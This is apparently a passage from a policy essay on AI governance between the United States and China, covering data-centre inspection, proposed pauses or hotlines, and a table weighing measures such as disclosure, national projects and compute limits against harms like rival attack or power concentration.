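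Inspection also conflicts with keeping model weights secure. Visitors to a data centre might learn how to break into it or where to strike it. Equipment that reports only a few agreed numbers could reduce this danger, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Large data centres are already visible from the air, so inspection would reveal little about their location.

American proposals differ on how to begin working with China. Amodei wants to coordinate on safety while keeping export controls, and welcomes a hotline that the two governments have arranged for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how large the other's lead is. The export controls would also preserve the advantage in computing power that worries Chinese planners. Lifland would instead pause American AI research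 as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A pause is a more convincing signal than a statement because it requires a sacrifice, but China would still need to verify it. The two countries could start with a limit that exposes few secrets, such as a cap on the total computing power at a short list of declared sites, and add other limits as they learned whether the inspections worked. This seems the most achievable way to reassure a rival, since neither country would have to hand over its models.

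### The measures and the harms

The table shows how far each measure would reduce the three harms if developers or governments carried it out faithfully.

| Measure | A rival attacks | A small group takes power | Laws and defences arrive late | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | Helps, if foreigners get access | Helps | Helps | Criminals get the models sooner |
| Access for selected outsiders | Little effect on states left out | Helps, if the developer does not choose them | Helps | More chances of a leak |
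| Disclosure and resident evaluators | Helps only if rivals receive the findings | Makes secret plots harder | Helps most | Competitors may learn something useful |
| A promise to assist the leader | Could make it more likely | Makes the leader stronger | Helps if the leader then slows down | Fewer competitors to check the leader |
| Sharing profits | Helps a little, if the promise is credible | Little effect, unless votes come with the money | Can pay for stronger institutions | Payments may start too late |
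| A national project | Probably makes it more likely | Moves the power to a government | Helps, if legislators are kept informed | No domestic competitors |
| An international project | Helps members; may alarm others | Depends on vetoes and who holds the weights | Helps, if members report to their legislatures | Harder to secure, and no laboratory outside it |
| Verified limits on computing power or use | Helps most among separate projects | Limits on use could help | Limits on computing power buy time | Inspectors may learn secrets |
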